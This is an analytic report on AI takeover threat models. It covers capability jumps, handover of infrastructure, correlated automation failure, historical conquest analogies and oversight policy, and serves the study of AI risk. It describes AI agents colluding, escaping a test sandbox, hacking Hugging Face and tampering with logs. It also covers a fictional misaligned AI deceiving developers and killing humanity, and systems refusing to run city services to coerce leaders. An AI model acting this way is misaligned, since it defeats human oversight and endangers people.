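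The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and members of the reading group disagreed about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. One doubted it because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Another thought American leaders would have refused a gamble with equal chances of supremacy and destruction, but that an AI system that cared less about risk might accept it. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have had much more difficulty dominating everyone else by the same means.

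### Routes from ability to power

The most ordinary way to turn a lead in capability into power is to make money. Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time. Leading AI companies now have much larger budgets, and one that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach $10 trillion.

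Money also depends on other people's cooperation. Customers have to buy, banks have to make payments, and courts have to enforce contracts. An AI system would need a person or a company to hold its property. Another member of the group replied that a project could steal wealth instead of earning it, and would not need most of the world economy if it could overcome the most important armies. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of people and equipment.

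Cyber operations need much less from the physical world: computers, electricity and a network connection. In 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

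The incident shows that AI agents can acquire access nobody meant to give them, but stealing information falls far short of controlling a country. Chan and colleagues think cyberattack and cyberdefence might keep pace with each other, since AI can speed up both. Defenders may still be slower in practice. For example, before installing a security update, a hospital has to check that it will not disable equipment, while an attacker does not care whether the equipment breaks.

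Military research usually needs factories, materials and soldiers as well as ideas. In a 2020 blog post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested that better software alone might be enough, for instance software that pilots drones, aims missile defences or analyses intelligence. The software would still have to run on weapons that someone had built and maintained. A state could use it directly, while a company or an AI system would need a state's cooperation or a way to hijack its weapons.

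An attacker may also need less from the physical world than a defender. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Persuasion leads to power only if the people persuaded can deliver what the persuader wants. Hendrik Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that good institutions make it difficult to gain power this way. If a dangerous action requires two officials and a physical key, winning over one official is not enough. Chan and colleagues worry about targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, who may have the authority to change such rules.

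Running many copies of a system makes the other routes easier. A company could assign millions of copies to research, sales or hacking at once. But every copy needs chips and electricity, and most of the chips are in data centres that people can disconnect. An escaped system would have to rent or steal its computers. Copies also need robots or human helpers to do physical work, so a million copies doing biology research would still have to wait for somebody to run their experiments.

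### How much a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is moving. Two companies might progress at today's pace, with one six months ahead, until the leader automates its research and begins to move ten times as fast. Six months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, but the leader has since made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the rival now speeds up tenfold too, it stays five years behind by that measure, although it is still six months behind in time.

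The gap would open more slowly if research sped up gradually, over the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate. When the leader first reached ten times its original pace, a rival following the same path six months later would be behind by about two years of progress at that original pace.

Copying can close most of the gap. If a rival's spies stole the leader's model and it was a month old when they got it to work, the rival would be ten months behind instead of five years, and it could use the model to speed up its own research. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so ideas already spread quickly, though they would spread more slowly if the leader stopped releasing its models.

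Rivals also buy chips from the same few manufacturers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so a better chip or an employee who changes jobs can help more than one of them. Grace argued that until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving it, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A very large lead can therefore open only after that point.

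The length of the lead in calendar time, six months, also matters. If the leader designs a new weapon and needs two years to build the factories for it, a rival that reaches an equally good design six months later can field the weapon six months after the leader does. The rival also has two years to notice the factories. A lead of five years' progress is most useful for things the leader can finish within six months, which are mostly digital.

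### Checks on power and "normal technology"

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power, within and between states and companies, work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A regulator can stop a company's plan if it understands the plan and acts in time. But a regulator with fifty analysts may find that its legal authority makes little difference if the company has the equivalent of millions of experts working around the clock. They accept, however, that the technology could spread quickly enough to preserve these checks, or could help defenders more than attackers.

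The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this kind of argument moves too easily from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they break "intelligence" down into capability and power, and use the distinction to reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compares AI to other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. It argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

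They expect AI to change society over decades because developers have to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Test scores can also mislead people about the early stages. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

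Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that bear on premise 5. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, which would not have made people as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends less on biology than on tools, including AI, so people would improve along with the systems they were competing against. Their reply is plausible if everyone has similar tools, but it is less reassuring if one company has a private model years ahead of the public ones.

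*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Slow adoption is also hard to apply to premise 5. Persuading hospitals and law firms to buy a product takes time, but a company can use its own new model the day it finishes training, and an attacker does not need its victims to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

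Slow adoption is a better objection to routes that require many people's cooperation, such as earning most of the world's income or supplying the world's armies. These routes could take years even for a company with a very large lead, and its rivals and the government would see it happening.

### How far experiments limit intelligence

Luuk gives a different reason to expect a delay. Power often requires new knowledge about the physical world, which researchers have to get by experiment. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, after they had built a large enough machine, which they could not have done in 1964 just by thinking faster.

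Luuk models research as a search through a pool of ideas, each of which takes the same time to test. A researcher picks the best idea available with probability b, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction p of the ideas in the pool would work, the chance that a given test succeeds is:

b + (1 − b) × p

In this model, an ordinary researcher has b = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has b = 0.9. When half the ideas would work, their chances of success are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligent researcher is only about 1.7 times as fast. When one idea in twenty would work, it is about 6.2 times as fast. However rare good ideas become, it is never more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

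In the simulations, superintelligence made research only 1.8 times as fast in the easiest case, where 70% of the knowledge was already available and the researchers added no useless ideas to the pool. Anyone could make progress there, so greater intelligence added little. With three useless ideas for every real one, the speedup was 7.5 times. It was 8.6 times for digital research that started from little knowledge and 8.9 times for physical research, where each test took 100 times as long. The superintelligent researcher still needed 979 units of time for the physical task, compared with about 10 for the digital one.

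The ninefold ceiling comes from the two values Luuk chose for b, and no one measured either. If ordinary researchers picked the best idea one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, the ceiling would be ninetyfold. The model also assumes that better researchers cannot make tests faster, for example by inventing a better instrument. Luuk acknowledges this but replies that scientists have to test new instruments too. Running many experiments in parallel would help, but not when each depends on the result of the one before.

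Even if the model is accurate, its results are largely compatible with premise 5. Being 8.9 times as fast would shorten a ten-year weapons programme to a little over 13 months. Luuk argues against a takeover within minutes to a couple of weeks, and the argument is strong if the takeover depends on inventing new physical technology. But whoever holds a lead only needs to be faster than the response. Luuk also accepts that digital research can be very quick, and that someone might cause a disaster with existing knowledge. In both cases, the main obstacle would be getting access to the necessary systems, and rules that make people wait for approval can create that obstacle. When Luuk added ten such delays to the digital simulation, the advantage of superintelligence fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

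### Whether rival AI systems would balance one another

People may be unable to monitor AI systems that think much faster than they do, but other AI systems might be able to. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed this in a 2007 talk at Stanford. He imagined many people and AI systems living under a kind of constitution, each with an interest in stopping anyone who broke the rules. A system that tried to seize power would then face opponents about as capable as itself.

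Such a balance depends on no system being too far ahead, so a sudden jump could upset it just when people needed it. It also requires the weaker systems to side with people. According to Bales, whether they would depends partly on whether AI systems can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people have anything to offer them, and whether they can make agreements with one another more reliably than with people. Systems that cared about human welfare might build safeguards for humanity, even if others did not care.

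Copies of a single model are poorly suited to monitoring each other. OpenAI had meant its 1,200 agents to work separately, but they found a way to cooperate against the rules of the test. Systems from competing companies, with different training, would have less in common, but they might still make a deal with each other or fight in a way that harmed everyone else.

States already balance one another's power, and they could do so without matching the leader's AI. They could threaten the leader's data centres or cut off its chip supply. But Chan and colleagues warn that a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack first. This kind of balancing might therefore prevent domination but also cause a war.

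### Small groups that conquered large societies

Christiano's calculation assumes that a group must become roughly as strong as everyone else combined before it can take over. Kokotajlo's blog post gives three historical cases against this. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes from opponents who had more cannons.

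Spanish and Portuguese soldiers had better technology than their opponents, but they still died in battle and came close to total defeat more than once. Kokotajlo thinks they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had more experience encountering unfamiliar societies. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a process of convincing people to obey. A small victory brings allies, who make the next victory easier. By analogy, an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions in which one faction's AI advisers end up in charge.

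These cases also weaken the hope that rivalry among AI systems would protect people. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves, but the Spanish still won. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could take over while competing fiercely with one another.

Readers of the post objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo accepts that it probably helped in the Americas, but replies that smallpox came after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the capital, and that it killed his allies as well. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque took ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them, which is a much smaller achievement than world domination.

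Holding a conquest is also harder than winning it. The Spanish governed through local elites for a long time, and the last indigenous rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk noted that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which did, split within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested that distance and language made large empires difficult to run. Neither would much hinder copies of an AI system that could message each other across the world in a second.

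Another reader asked why small, well-armed groups do not take over countries today, and suggested that powerful states might punish any group that tried. The Aztecs and Incas had no powerful state to protect them and little warning. Governments have been reading about AI takeover for years, but that helps only if they can recognise an attempt when it begins.

The conquerors also arrived with bodies, weapons and a claim to speak for a distant king, which got them their first audiences. An AI system in a laboratory would have none of these. Kokotajlo estimates that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Many had joined because they resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. If the comparison holds, an AI system would need many people, or machines already at work, to act on its behalf, even though it would not need to be stronger than humanity.

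## How earlier handover changes the effect of a jump

Local allies made up most of Cortés's army, and an AI system in a laboratory would have no such allies. But if people had already handed the running of warehouses, power stations and police databases to AI systems, a system that suddenly became far more capable would have machines in place that could act for it. In this combined route, a moderate amount of handover and a moderate jump could together cause a catastrophe that neither could cause alone.

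### Four situations

Suppose a misaligned AI system manages part of a country's electricity supply. Who could stop it depends on how much else people have handed over to AI and whether the system has just become much more capable.

| | No jump in capability | Jump in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Little handover | Its operator switches it off, and staff do the work | Its developer, if anyone notices in time; after that, the government, by cutting off its computers |
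| Much handover | Mostly other AI systems of similar ability; people can replace it if those systems keep working | Perhaps nobody, if older AI systems can't follow what it is doing and people can't run the services |

With little handover and no jump, people would probably survive even a widespread failure. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) considered what would happen if every system built with deep learning, the method behind current AI, turned against people at once. He thought people would probably be all right, though he did not find it totally obvious.

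A jump makes the system harder to outwit, but if little has been handed over to AI, people still carry out most decisions. The system would have to persuade people, pay them or hack computers to get everything it needed, and each attempt could expose it. A government could also disconnect whole data centres, because a society that hardly uses AI could cope with the disruption.

People who have handed over a great deal to AI also leave most of the monitoring to it. In the world Christiano described in the talk, AI systems design and run factories, write most code, handle lawsuits, make most trades and would fight a war. One misbehaving system is not a serious problem there, since others would oppose or report it. Christiano added that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could take over if they all acted together, and that people are safe in those futures because the systems would not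 try.

A jump in capability after extensive handover weakens both defences. The monitoring systems are less capable than the system they monitor, and switching everything off does more harm than people can bear. The new system might not even have to seize its position, because many customers move their agents to a better model when an AI company releases one. A model that takes over a retailer's ordering in this way gets the passwords, contracts and spending limits that the retailer gave to the previous one, although nobody has decided to trust the new model with them.

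Extensive handover would help if the new system were aligned, because the system could find flaws in the older systems and handover would let it repair them quickly. Handover therefore increases the effect of a jump, whether good or bad, and the danger of combining the two depends heavily on how likely the leading system is to be misaligned.

### Correlated automation failure

Extensive handover could lead to sudden catastrophe even without a jump in capability. *What failure looks like* describes how this could happen, starting with AI systems that seek influence. While people can still correct or replace these systems, their best way to gain influence is to be useful, so they earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People deal with each case, but they struggle to tell how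 much would go wrong if many systems failed together, and reducing the danger is expensive.

Eventually society would be unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. Society could pass this point without any visible change, but from then on a system that seeks influence would gain more from whatever control it held after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

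Christiano expects the change to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. A few AI systems would fail in response to the shock. This would put other systems in conditions they weren't trained for, so more would fail, and frightened people would make mistakes too. Some of the failing systems would be seeking influence and others would just be breaking down, and at first it might look like any other disaster. But afterwards, people would be left with capable, influence-seeking systems that they could not remove.

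In the 2023 talk, Christiano explains why separate systems might turn against humans at the same time. The most capable systems may share a flaw if developers build them all in a similar way. They also face the same incentives. A system that tries to take over alone will fail because the others will stop it, so trying makes sense only if enough others join in. He compares this to a revolt or a coup. The situation is stable if every system behaves because the others do, but it is also stable if nothing deters any of them.

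A small difference might decide whether a fault stays contained or spreads to every system. In an invented case, eleven AI systems run a country's services, and a fault knocks out one of them. Of the other ten, one would stop cooperating once one system had stopped, another once two had, and so on up to ten, so the single fault brings down all eleven. In a second country, identical except that the most easily triggered system waits until two others have stopped, the same fault would spread no further. The day before the fault, the two countries would have looked equally safe from outside. A jump in capability could make the second country as fragile as the first, because systems that expect a takeover to succeed would join in sooner.

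Coordination is the weak point of this account. Systems from different companies may have different aims and little idea of what the others would do, and one that acted too early would be switched off. Many human conspiracies fail for similar reasons. Copies of a single model would coordinate more easily, since in the same situation they will often make the same choice without communicating. The number of different models a society relies on may therefore matter as much as how much it has handed over to AI.

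Christiano put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent and said that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably come first. Tests up to late 2026 have mostly found models that cut corners to finish a task, which is some reassurance. But Christiano also gave a reason why warnings might stop. Suppose an AI system disables a server to hide a mistake, and its developers train it not to do that. It may learn never to do such things, or to do them only when nobody can correct it afterwards. Developers could not tell from its behaviour in small cases which lesson it had learned. As they get better at correcting small failures, there may be fewer medium-sized ones to alarm people.

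### Orders that have no effect

Christiano also imagined a loss of control without any visible disaster. As governments automate their police, civil service and armed forces, leaders come to depend on a long chain of machines to carry out their decisions. One day, military leaders give an order that isn't carried out, and any response they attempt has to go through the same machines.

Some readers took the essay to mean that AI would take control without force. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, objected in a comment that it left people thinking there would be no robot armies. He expected any army worth having to be robotic by then, so people could not defeat the AI systems even if all of humanity united against them.

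This comment explains why an ignored order would be so serious. Leaders whose computers stop obeying them can send troops to the data centre if they still have human soldiers, but if the army is automated, they have nobody to send. The takeover would be bloodless only because resistance would be hopeless. So automating the armed forces does more to make a loss of control permanent than automating shops or offices, even if it involves far fewer jobs.

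### A shift in power without a jump

Power can also shift suddenly when staff leave. A city might use AI systems to run the ordering, pumping and deliveries that provide its food and water, and hold 30 days of reserves. While the old staff are still there, people could restore these services by hand in 10 days. If the systems refused to work, residents would live off the reserves for those 10 days, and the city would then manage without the systems.

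Once the staff have gone, restoring the services takes 90 days but the reserves last only 30, so the city's leaders would have to give in to almost any demand from the systems. If staff leave steadily over ten years, the time needed rises by eight days a year and passes 30 days after two and a half years. From then on, the systems could force the leaders to give in by refusing to run the services. Their influence would have become power, although they would be no more capable than before and nobody would have chosen to give it to them. Residents would have no reason to notice the change while the water was still running.

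A jump in capability would bring that date forward. Suppose the systems become able to obstruct the people restoring the services, for instance by locking them out of computers or giving them false readings. A refusal is decisive when

s × T > R

Here T is the number of days the restoration would take without obstruction, s is how many times longer the obstruction makes it, and R is the number of days the reserves last. At the start, when T is 10, the systems would have to make the work take more than three times as long. When T has reached 25, they would only have to make it take slightly more than 1.2 times as long. Systems that could make it take 1.5 times as long (s = 1.5) could defeat the city after 15 months of staff leaving instead of 30.

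In practice, the city could install an older version of the software or a competitor's product, perhaps within a day, and neighbouring cities could send supplies and workers. These options work only if the replacement does not have the same flaw and the neighbours' systems are still running, so correlated failures are much worse than isolated ones. The AI systems may also depend on people for electricity and repairs, so refusing could harm them too.

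### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated systems have already failed together in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September. A large investment firm had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts tied to the later level of a share index. The program was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading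 volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

Many other firms had set their programs to pause after large price movements so that people could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed many of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices more than 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent, others for $100,000. (US prosecutors later said that a London trader's fake orders had contributed to the crash, so the selling program was probably not the only cause.)

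The recovery began when the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were trading at normal prices again. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The market could recover because the exchange could halt the trading programs from outside, and none of them tried to get round the halt. People also had their own ideas of what the companies were worth, could do without the shares for an hour, and could undo trades afterwards. A power cut at a hospital or an attack by an automated army can't be undone like that. The crash is good evidence that separate systems can fail together within minutes without any plan to do so, but we can learn little from it about systems that would try to prevent a recovery.

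### Eroded resilience and a trigger

A series of smaller harms could also leave society vulnerable to collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes a sudden, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually make society less able to recover from shocks, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

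The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually class these as social or ethical risks and study them separately from existential ones. Years of fake recordings, for example, might leave people unwilling to believe official announcements. If a bank run then started, a central banker's speech might no longer stop it from spreading to the whole economy.

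Unlike Christiano's account, this one does not require AI systems that seek influence, or even very capable ones. It also covers more than handover, since fake recordings can damage trust in a country that has handed nothing over to AI. It fits the combined route if the trigger is a jump in capability. For example, a company's new model might find thousands of flaws in widely used software when hospitals and water companies no longer have staff who can work without that software.

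It is hard to explain why people could never recover. Countries have rebuilt after wars, famines and the collapse of governments, although none of them had depended on AI. In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems remain in place after the collapse and obstruct rebuilding. Without such systems, the accumulative hypothesis needs some other obstacle to recovery. The hypothesis is also difficult to test in advance, because Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, and a society might discover one only by crossing it.

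### A jump before wide handover

The main difficulty for the combined route is that the faster AI improves, the less time people have to hand things over to it first. In 2019, Christiano thought that with a very fast takeoff, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead. Most American businesses were still not using AI in spring 2026, so a jump within the next year or so would come before most of the economy had handed much over to AI.

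AI companies are the exception. Handover at one of them could matter more than handover at many ordinary firms, because a company that hands over its research to AI also hands over much of the work of building the next system and checking whether it is safe. Anthropic estimates that AI already led about a quarter of its research and development work in August 2026.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows how this might happen. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then most of its research. By June 2027, it is running about 250,000 copies of its AI, and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. Managers also start to use the AI for strategic decisions, including how to deal with the government. They are wary at first but become less so as its advice turns out well. The AI then does most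 of the work on a successor, which is misaligned and too capable for the older AI to supervise.

When researchers find evidence that the successor has deceived them, a small group of executives and officials has to decide what to do. In one ending, they carry on because China is only a few months behind. The government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and among policymakers, and the AI directs a rapid expansion of robot manufacturing. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company shuts down the misaligned system and builds a safer one, and a committee of company leaders and government officials ends up with power over humanity's future.

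In the scenario, OpenBrain hands over its research before the jump. The government hands over the army and much of its decision-making only after it, because the new system is so useful and a rival is so close. Wide handover can therefore come after a jump as well as before it. Ordinary firms have been slow to adopt AI, which is a reason to doubt that this would happen within months, although a government that believed it was in an arms race might move much faster than they do. The scenario also depends on many steps, any of which might not happen. It shows that the combined route can start with very little handover outside one company, but not how likely that is.

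The scenario also relies on one company being ahead. A later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only one month behind. At the pace *AI 2027* reaches in September 2027, when a year of progress in AI software takes a week, one month would equal about four years of progress. The competitors would still reach the same point a month later. A month might be long enough for the leader to break into computers that other people already rely on, but not to build an army of robots. A short lead is therefore more useful in a society that has already automated a great deal.

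### Christiano's view in November 2026

In 2019, Christiano thought that an AI failure would probably not come from a powerful system taking its creators by surprise. By late 2026, he considered something close to this an urgent danger. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that AI posed a severe risk of taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

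The one-in-three chance is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% includes the possibility that somebody will. Dividing the 10% by the one-in-three chance would therefore understate how likely Christiano thinks a takeover would be once superintelligence existed.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario Christiano described. A large group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the start to a far larger version of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The scenario depends on handover inside the company, where agents already do much of the work, and on a society that runs on networked computers, but it does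 not require most firms to have given AI any authority.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that two recent developments influenced Christiano. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, that companies are increasingly automating AI development itself, so the amount and quality of work going into it could rise very quickly.

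Both developments are evidence about capability, and they make premise 4 more plausible. They are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would seek power or manage to take it. On those questions, Christiano relies on older arguments and his view of the available safeguards. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also doubts companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong. Even if they did, slowing down could be painful, because the companies' security is too weak to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model and continuing without them.

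In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about speed. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone will set off an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They also disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem pleasant. Patel reports that they still agreed on a lot, including that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

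In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between them. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He thinks humanity could lose control of its future in 2027, but that this is unlikely. He also distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover. Handover could put a long time between the two. In the city with 30 days of reserves, the point of no return might come after two and a half years of staff leaving, and the systems might not refuse an order until a decade later.

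After the report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised another objection to METR's evidence in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year. The post suggested that training reasoning models might simply have boosted Anthropic's scores later than OpenAI's. Scores for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this reading, both accelerations had the same cause, and AI's help with research need not explain either. This weakens the argument that METR's comparison already allows for reasoning models, since their main effect on Anthropic may have come later.

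Much of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, but future scores should help. If a new training method caused the change, progress should settle at the faster rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising, at least for a while.

The answer would also affect how much handover to expect before AI becomes superhuman. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that is right, firms and governments will have well over a decade in which to hand over work to AI systems and lose the staff who used to do it. The danger would then be closer to the one Christiano described in 2019 than to the one he described in 2026.

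## Measures proposed against each step

Christiano's and Erdil's forecasts are so far apart that it is hard to know how long governments have to prepare. Mowshowitz argues that a plan should not depend on the crucial events being years away, but should still work if they come after 2027. No single measure meets both requirements. Keeping people involved in ordinary decisions would do little about a misaligned system in a laboratory, and slowing AI research would not stop firms from handing more work to the systems they already have.

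### Limiting handover and drift

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They offer partial remedies, beginning with measurement. Governments could track how many major company decisions AI systems make, or how much money those systems spend without supervision. This would cost little, but the obvious statistics could mislead. Counting signatures would attribute every hire to the recruiter, even if software had chosen the shortlist. It would be more informative to plant errors in the AI's recommendations and see how many the recruiter catches.

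Another proposal is to limit the influence of AI, for example by restricting what AI systems may own or by taxing the revenue they generate. If a planner costs a firm €60,000 a year and an AI system does the same job for €5,000, a tax would have to reach €55,000 a year to remove the saving. A foreign competitor that did not pay the tax could then undercut the firm. Smaller taxes would slow the replacement of workers and raise money for those who lose their jobs, though those people would then depend on the government.

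The remaining remedies strengthen people's influence. Democratic institutions could become faster and more representative, and AI delegates could argue for people's interests in negotiations too quick or complicated for them to follow. A delegate would help only if it represented its user faithfully, and using one is also a form of handover. Evidence that people rate chatbots well after adopting false beliefs from them suggests that users would be poor judges of their own delegates.

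A more direct answer to premise 2 is to keep people able to run critical services. A law, for instance, could require the city with 30 days of food and water to show in a yearly exercise that its staff can restore supplies by hand within 20 days. AI systems that refused to work could then exhaust the city's supplies only by making the restoration take more than 1.5 times as long, or more than three times as long if the city had 60 days of reserves. The city would have to pay for the warehouses and extra staff, and a similar rule for private companies would have to cover all competitors. These measures would not prevent a takeover that begins in a laboratory, and a government that kept all its water engineers could still stop caring what citizens want.

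### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some police work. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

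Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes account of Bainbridge's problem, that people who watch a reliable machine stop checking it. But a recruiter with the right to reject a shortlist also needs time to read other applications, and providing that time would cancel much of the money the employer hoped to save through automation. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, where a loss of control would be hardest to reverse.

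In a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If many countries signed and enforced it, firms that kept people in charge would lose less business to foreign rivals. A compact limited to general principles would require little of governments and change little, because a government can endorse human control while its staff approve whatever the software recommends.

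### Early warning of a jump

To prevent or slow a sudden rise in capability, people first have to know that it is beginning. Chan and colleagues therefore make visibility into automated AI research the first of their three priorities for policymakers, ahead of finding ways to steer an intelligence explosion and preparing to live through one.

Companies would report how much of their research AI systems do and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. They would also report how they divide spending between human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need the spending figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. They now have to rely on data from before AI did much of the work.

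The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or do not specify what to measure. A company could therefore comply without disclosing a large acceleration in its research.

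Another proposal is to place independent auditors inside companies, as some regulators do with banks and nuclear plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and it has since begun working with them. The main drawback is that trade secrets could leak, which would also help anyone trying to build a dangerous system. A voluntary arrangement lets the company decide what outsiders may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. A legal right to publish their conclusions would make auditors' warnings more dependable, though somebody would still have to act on them.

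### Slowing automated research

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They argued that the world may need the option of gaining time and does not have it, because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

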